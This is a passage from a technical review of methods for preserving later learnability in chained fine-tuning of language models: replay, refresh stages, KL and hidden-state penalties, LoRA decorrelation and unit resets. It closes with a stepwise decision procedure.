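Replay also seems to work with a rough substitute for pretraining data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen instruction models with LoRA on tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines. Plain LoRA training could severely damage general abilities, even though the number of trained parameters was less than 0.5% of the model's total. Replaying random web pages and penalizing drift preserved general knowledge without hindering the new task. The paper defines replay rate as the number of replay examples per target example,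 so a rate of 0.25 means that 20% of the examples are replay.

Replay may also permit faster training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) studied models with 6 million parameters, trained on English and then on Spanish until every run reached the same Spanish loss. It reports that a high learning rate in the Spanish phase normally caused more forgetting, but that with replay the model could train at a high rate and reach the target loss sooner without the extra forgetting. A team that has lowered its learning rate to protect old skills could try raising it again after adding replay.

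None of these experiments measured how well the model learned another task afterwards. Riemer and colleagues write that their method preserves plasticity, by which they mean the ability to learn the current task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found a limit to replay in continued pretraining, where early exposure to a domain kept its advantage at every replay setting.

A team can choose the replay share by watching the loss on old text. *Replay on Demand* (2026), also a study of continued pretraining, uses as its signal the current loss on a replay example minus the original model's loss on it. If the loss on a passage was 2.10 and is now 2.25, the signal is 0.15. In a chain, subtracting the loss of the checkpoint from just before the current stage instead would isolate the rise during that stage. The signal misses forgetting that does not raise the loss on the available replay data, and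 it does not measure plasticity.

Replay's share of the budget is too large if the target score drops below that of the ordinary run. If old skills hold steady but the model still learns the next task poorly, forgetting was probably not the problem, and increasing replay's share is unlikely to help.

### A refresh stage

After a stage that has strongly compressed the model's representations, Liu and colleagues add a refresh, which trains the model on general instruction data using a small fraction of the original token budget. This suits a team that receives a finished checkpoint and cannot rerun the stage that produced it.

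A refresh makes sense only if more training will follow, because its purpose is to make the model easier to train. The extra stage could also weaken what the model has just learned, so a team can keep the original checkpoint for release and start the next stage from a refreshed copy.

The length of the refresh is best found by experiment. After a stage of 100 million tokens, one could save checkpoints after 1, 2 and 5 million tokens of refresh, then measure each checkpoint's target score and how well it learns in later training. The refresh should end when later learning levels off or the target score drops by more than a margin fixed in advance.

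Safety behaviour needs particular care because general instruction data mostly trains the model to answer, which can weaken its tendency to refuse. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* found that even chains of ordinary tasks can make a model much more willing to comply with harmful requests. A refresh may be much shorter than those chains and do less damage, but it still risks making the model more compliant with such requests.

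The tables for the Qwen chain don't rule out this risk. The table of target scores ends with safety SFT, and the table that includes the refresh has no target scores. The model could therefore have lost some of its refusals when its later learning recovered.

A safety test for a refresh should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. If the model starts to comply with the harmful ones, adding examples of both kinds to the refresh may prevent this. Another option is to move safety tuning to the end of the chain, so that no later stage can undo it.

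Comparing a separate refresh with replay on the same texts tests whether the refresh is worthwhile. One model trains on 95 million tokens of safety data followed by 5 million of general instructions, and the other trains on the same 100 million tokens in random order. If both learn the next task equally well, replay is preferable because it is simpler. A control that replaces the general instructions with text from an unrelated domain would show whether the content of the instructions matters.

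### Penalties on drift, and learning in prompts

A KL penalty discourages the model from changing its outputs. Riemer and colleagues add it to the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its starting point and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.01$, forgetting almost stopped, at a small cost to learning the new task. With $\beta=0.001$, the model learned the task as well as before and forgot less than a seventh as much.

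In a chain, the choice of reference model changes what the penalty protects. Using the pretrained base works against everything the model learned in earlier stages, including refusals, while using the previous checkpoint preserves that learning but lets drift build up from stage to stage. Either way, if the penalty is computed only on the current stage's prompts, the model can still drift on other text, which is a reason to compute it on replay data as well.

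Riemer and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning takes 1.5 times the usual computation, because the reference model must also process every example. With LoRA, switching off the adapter recovers the reference model, so a second copy in memory is unnecessary. They also expect almost no extra computation with LoRA, which seems too optimistic. The two models' hidden states differ after the first adapted layer, so the reference model still needs its own pass through the remaining layers.

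A penalty that is too strong slows progress on the target task. If the measured drift hardly changes, the penalty is too weak for a useful test.

Fast-Slow Training (FST), the method of Tiwari and colleagues, reduces drift in another way by putting part of the learning into prompts. An appendix compares it with the usual remedies on their sequence of HoVer, CodeIO and physics. The replay variant drew 20% of each batch from earlier tasks, and the KL variant used a coefficient of 0.001 with the base model as reference. At the end of the run, accuracy on CodeIO was:

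| Training | CodeIO accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain RL | 20.4% |
| RL with replay | 19.1% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 20.2% |
| RL with a prompt optimised once per task | 34.2% |
| FST, with prompts revised throughout | 40.6% |

Replay and the KL penalty made no useful difference. Every variant, including plain RL, ended between 44% and 46% on HoVer, so replay had little forgetting to prevent. Replay also meant a fifth fewer CodeIO problems in each batch. The comparison includes only one KL coefficient, so a stronger penalty could have helped. Even so, the result suggests that a remedy for forgetting or drift won't necessarily restore learning on the next task.

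FST's lead doesn't seem to depend on keeping many prompts. Its average over the three tasks was 49.0% with two prompts, 51.4% with four and 49.7% with eight, and each beat every RL variant. On this average, FST beat a prompt optimised once per task by 2.6 points, much less than on CodeIO.

Prompts add capacity, so FST does not strictly meet the standard of equal resources. GPT-5.2 revises the prompts, so knowledge from a stronger model can enter through them. The prompt search also uses compute. It can evaluate up to 960 answers every six steps, while RL itself samples 1,536 in that time. On HoVer-hard, an FST step took about 100 seconds, compared with 60 for plain RL. Reusing answers from the prompt search cut the training step to about 47 seconds, excluding the search itself.

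The main warning sign is that the model depends on its prompt. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights scored 21.2% with the evolved prompt but only 11.6% with the original prompt. The base model scored 10.6% with the evolved prompt. A later stage that replaced the prompt would lose nearly half of the score. Tiwari and colleagues tried to distil the prompt's effect into the weights, but the result levelled off well below FST.

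### Penalties on hidden states

Liu and colleagues also penalise similar hidden states directly. They sample $m$ response tokens from a batch, subtract the mean hidden state and compute

$$\mathcal L_{\cos}=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\left(\frac{\tilde h_i\cdot\tilde h_j}{\lVert\tilde h_i\rVert\,\lVert\tilde h_j\rVert}\right)^2$$

The training loss is the task loss plus a coefficient $\beta$ times a penalty, which is the mean squared cosine between pairs of states. For three states from a larger batch, with pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the squares are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.01, so the penalty over these three pairs is $0.90/3=0.30$. With $\beta=0.1$, it adds 0.03 to the loss. The slope of a squared cosine is proportional to the cosine, so the penalty pushes eight times as hard on the most similar pair's cosine as on the least similar pair's.

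The computation is small. For 512 tokens in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1,536-dimensional hidden states, the pairwise products in one layer need about 0.05% of the arithmetic of the forward pass. Finding a good $\beta$ and set of layers will take far more computation, because each setting needs its own training run.

A model can lower this penalty by adding useless variance. Suppose the three states have length 1 and training gives each an extra component of length 1, at right angles to the original states and to the other extra components. The cosines halve to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05, and the penalty drops from 0.30 to 0.075. The original components are as similar as before, and the extra ones may carry no information about the text.

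This could even make the next task harder. A normalisation layer would rescale the longer vectors and halve the variance of the original components in the next layer's input. Effective rank might rise while the useful signal weakened.

Cosines don't depend on length, so the penalty also doesn't stop the states from shrinking. If they do shrink, Liu and colleagues suggest adding a variance floor, which penalises variance below a set level. But random variance can satisfy the floor too. A better safeguard is to check whether a linear classifier can still predict useful categories that weren't used in training from the hidden states.

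*An early test on chained tasks*

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduces R3F, a fine-tuning method that runs each example twice, once normally and once with a little random noise added to the input embeddings. R3F penalises the difference between the two output distributions, measured by the KL divergence in both directions. A variant called R4F also limits how strongly the classifier on top can amplify changes in its input.

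They define collapse as a loss of representations that are useful across tasks, which can happen without a lower effective rank. They are right that distance alone is not enough to measure it, because adding the same constant vector to every representation moves them all but removes no information.

"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" tested for collapse by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, on the sentiment task SST-2 with different methods. It then froze each fine-tuned model and trained a new linear layer for each of six other language tasks. On every task, R3F or R4F gave the best features and standard fine-tuning gave the worst.

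They then trained the model on SST-2, QNLI, QQP and RTE in sequence. After each stage, they used a linear classifier to test how well the representations still supported SST-2. The classifier's performance fell under standard fine-tuning and varied much less under their methods. In a third experiment, they repeated the sequence for three cycles and tested the representations on each task just before training the model on it again. The representations stayed more useful under R4F than under standard fine-tuning.

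The chain that returns to SST-2 mainly measures how well the model retains an old task. The linear tests on other tasks come closer to measuring later learning, but they freeze the model, while a real next stage could rebuild features the frozen model lacks. The study doesn't report effective rank, so it can't show whether its methods kept more directions of the representation in use.

R3F takes about a third more computation than standard fine-tuning, the equivalent of four forward passes instead of three. Aghajanyan and colleagues used penalty weights from 0.1 to 5 on the classification tasks and noise of $10^{-5}$. Since KL divergence grows with the square of a small disturbance, such noise should hardly affect the penalty. Their settings also include dropout, which switches off random units during training. If dropout differs between the two passes, it may account for much of the benefit.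 Running R3F with the noise set to zero would test this.

A related method, from *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), penalises hidden states for moving away from their pretrained values, with an option to allow transformations from a set chosen in advance. In its simplest form, this penalty rises when noise is added, so it does not have the cosine penalty's loophole. The paper also cites evidence that reinitialising the top layers can improve fine-tuning, so applying the penalty to every layer may preserve features that the new task needs to replace.

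*Evidence that less spread can help*

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested whether spreading out the hidden states is a good aim. Their penalty can raise or lower isotropy, which is how evenly variance is spread across directions. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks, with five seeds for each setting.

The best version with reduced isotropy beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and lost in five. Most gains were below one point. BERT's F1 score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, rose from 87.0 to 87.8, while DistilBERT's accuracy on QNLI fell from 87.4% to 86.3%. The isotropy penalty added two settings to tune, with 24 combinations, so a wider search could explain some of the smaller gains. The wider search is a weaker explanation for why increasing isotropy tended to lower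 performance.

They compared this with CosReg, a penalty based on the average cosine similarity of raw hidden states. CosReg moved the mean of the states towards zero but left them dominated by a few directions. After fine-tuning on SST-2, isotropy scores were only 0.004 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. ALBERT's accuracy on RTE dropped from 71.3% to 66.0%. The penalty of Liu and colleagues subtracts the mean before squaring the cosines, so a model can't reduce it just by shifting the mean.

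A classifier benefits when examples of the same class form a tight cluster, and Rudman and Eickhoff cite work showing that clustering and isotropy are incompatible. This explains why isotropy can hurt the current task, but it is weak evidence that isotropy would hurt the next one, which may depend on differences within those clusters. Safety tuning raises the same conflict because the model has to respond similarly to very different harmful requests, and a diversity penalty on the refusal tokens would work against that.

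The two lines of evidence are therefore compatible. A team that tries such a penalty should monitor the target score and also run the penalty with its sign reversed. If later learning improves with both signs, wider hidden states are not the reason.

### Penalties on repeated weight changes

For LoRA, Liu and colleagues add a term that discourages a stage from writing to the same output directions as its predecessors:

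$$\mathcal L_{\text{decorr}}=\eta\sum_\ell\left\lVert Q_\ell^{t\top}Q_\ell^{<t}\right\rVert_F^2$$

Here $Q_\ell^t$ contains the output directions of the current update to adapted matrix $\ell$, and $Q_\ell^{<t}$ contains those of all earlier updates. The coefficient $\eta$ must be chosen carefully because the term is a sum. With 16 directions per update and an overlap score of 0.5 with one earlier stage, each matrix contributes 8. Qwen2.5-1.5B has nearly 200 such matrices if every attention and feed-forward projection has an adapter, so even $\eta=0.01$ would add about 16 to the loss, far more than a typical SFT loss. Averaging over the matrices makes $\eta$ easier to set.

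LoRA normally sets one of its two thin matrices to zero, so at the start of training its update has no directions to compare. One option is to switch on the penalty after a few steps. Another is to penalise the part of that matrix that lies in the old directions, which is well defined from the start. Storing the old directions takes little memory.

Orthogonal LoRA methods limit the overlap between adapters for different tasks. O-LoRA, for example, gives each task a new adapter, freezes the earlier ones and penalises overlap between the new directions and the old. A stricter approach projects the old directions out of the new adapter after every training step. This guarantees zero overlap, but it also prevents the new task from reusing old directions that would help.

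Methods can separate a new update from earlier ones by output direction or by input pattern. An update that writes to different output directions can still change the model's response to old inputs, but one that responds only to patterns absent from old inputs leaves the layer's output on those inputs unchanged. Separating input patterns therefore protects better against forgetting, although separating output directions fits the compression argument better.

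A model can also run out of separate directions for new stages. Three earlier stages at rank 16 occupy at most 48 directions, a small part of a 1,536-dimensional output. But the key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-1.5B have only 256 outputs, so 16 such stages could occupy all 256 directions.

Liu and colleagues note that decorrelation may help simply by giving the LoRA adapter more usable capacity, so the necessary control is to raise the rank without any decorrelation penalty. Training at ranks 16 and 32, each with and without the penalty, would separate the effect of capacity from that of decorrelation. If rank 32 alone does as well as rank 16 with the penalty, added capacity is enough to explain the benefit.

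Changing the rank can also change the effective step size. LoRA multiplies its update by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank. With the paper's default of $\alpha=32$, going from rank 16 to rank 32 lowers this factor from 2 to 1. The control should therefore keep $\alpha/r$ constant or retune the learning rate for each rank.

The penalty has failed if overlap falls but later learning stays the same, or if the target score drops because the current stage needs a direction that an earlier stage used. There is little overlap to reduce when RL follows SFT, since the two updates are already nearly perpendicular in the public chains Qi and colleagues examined.

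### Resetting inactive units

Resets address a different cause, units that have stopped contributing. In the image networks of Dohare and colleagues, repeatedly resetting a few little-used units eliminated the loss of plasticity. Each reset gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. This barely changes the network's output at first, but the unit is active again, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient and can learn.

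Resetting inactive units calls for more caution in a pretrained language model than in those networks, which started from random weights. A unit that looks inactive on a probe corpus may respond to a rare language or an uncommon fact, and resetting it would delete that knowledge. Units in many current models also rarely output exactly zero, so the number counted as inactive depends on an arbitrary threshold.

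Resets are also harder to combine with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, because LoRA freezes the original weights. A reset unit could then change only through the low-rank update, which it shares with every other unit in the matrix.

Tiwari and colleagues cite the work on resets when they discuss plasticity loss, but they do not include resets as a baseline in their continual-learning comparison. Liu and colleagues do not test resets as an intervention either, so neither study provides evidence on whether resets help in a post-training chain.

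A first step that takes little compute is to count inactive units on a broad set of texts after every stage. If the count has not risen since the base model, resets have nothing to repair. If it has, researchers can reset a very small share of units and immediately measure held-out loss. If loss jumps, some of those units were still in use.

### A short decision procedure

1. Train the checkpoint and the base model on two new tasks under the same budget. If the checkpoint learns about as well, leave the chain alone.
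2. If only RL goes badly, check the output format and the success rate first, then try a better prompt or a few worked examples.
3. Test earlier checkpoints of the stage. Use one of them if it gives better later learning at an acceptable target score.
4. If you can rerun the stage, add 5% replay, and go to 10% or 20% only if later learning keeps improving. If you can't, try a short refresh and repeat the safety tests.
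5. If the model has drifted far, add a KL penalty, starting at 0.001 for SFT.
6. Choose any further intervention by what you measure: a decorrelation term for high update overlap, a penalty on hidden states for lost variance in useful directions, and resets for a rise in inactive units.
7. Compare each candidate with an ordinary run at the same target score, token total and adapter capacity, using several seeds. Keep the cheapest one that improves later learning on both tasks.
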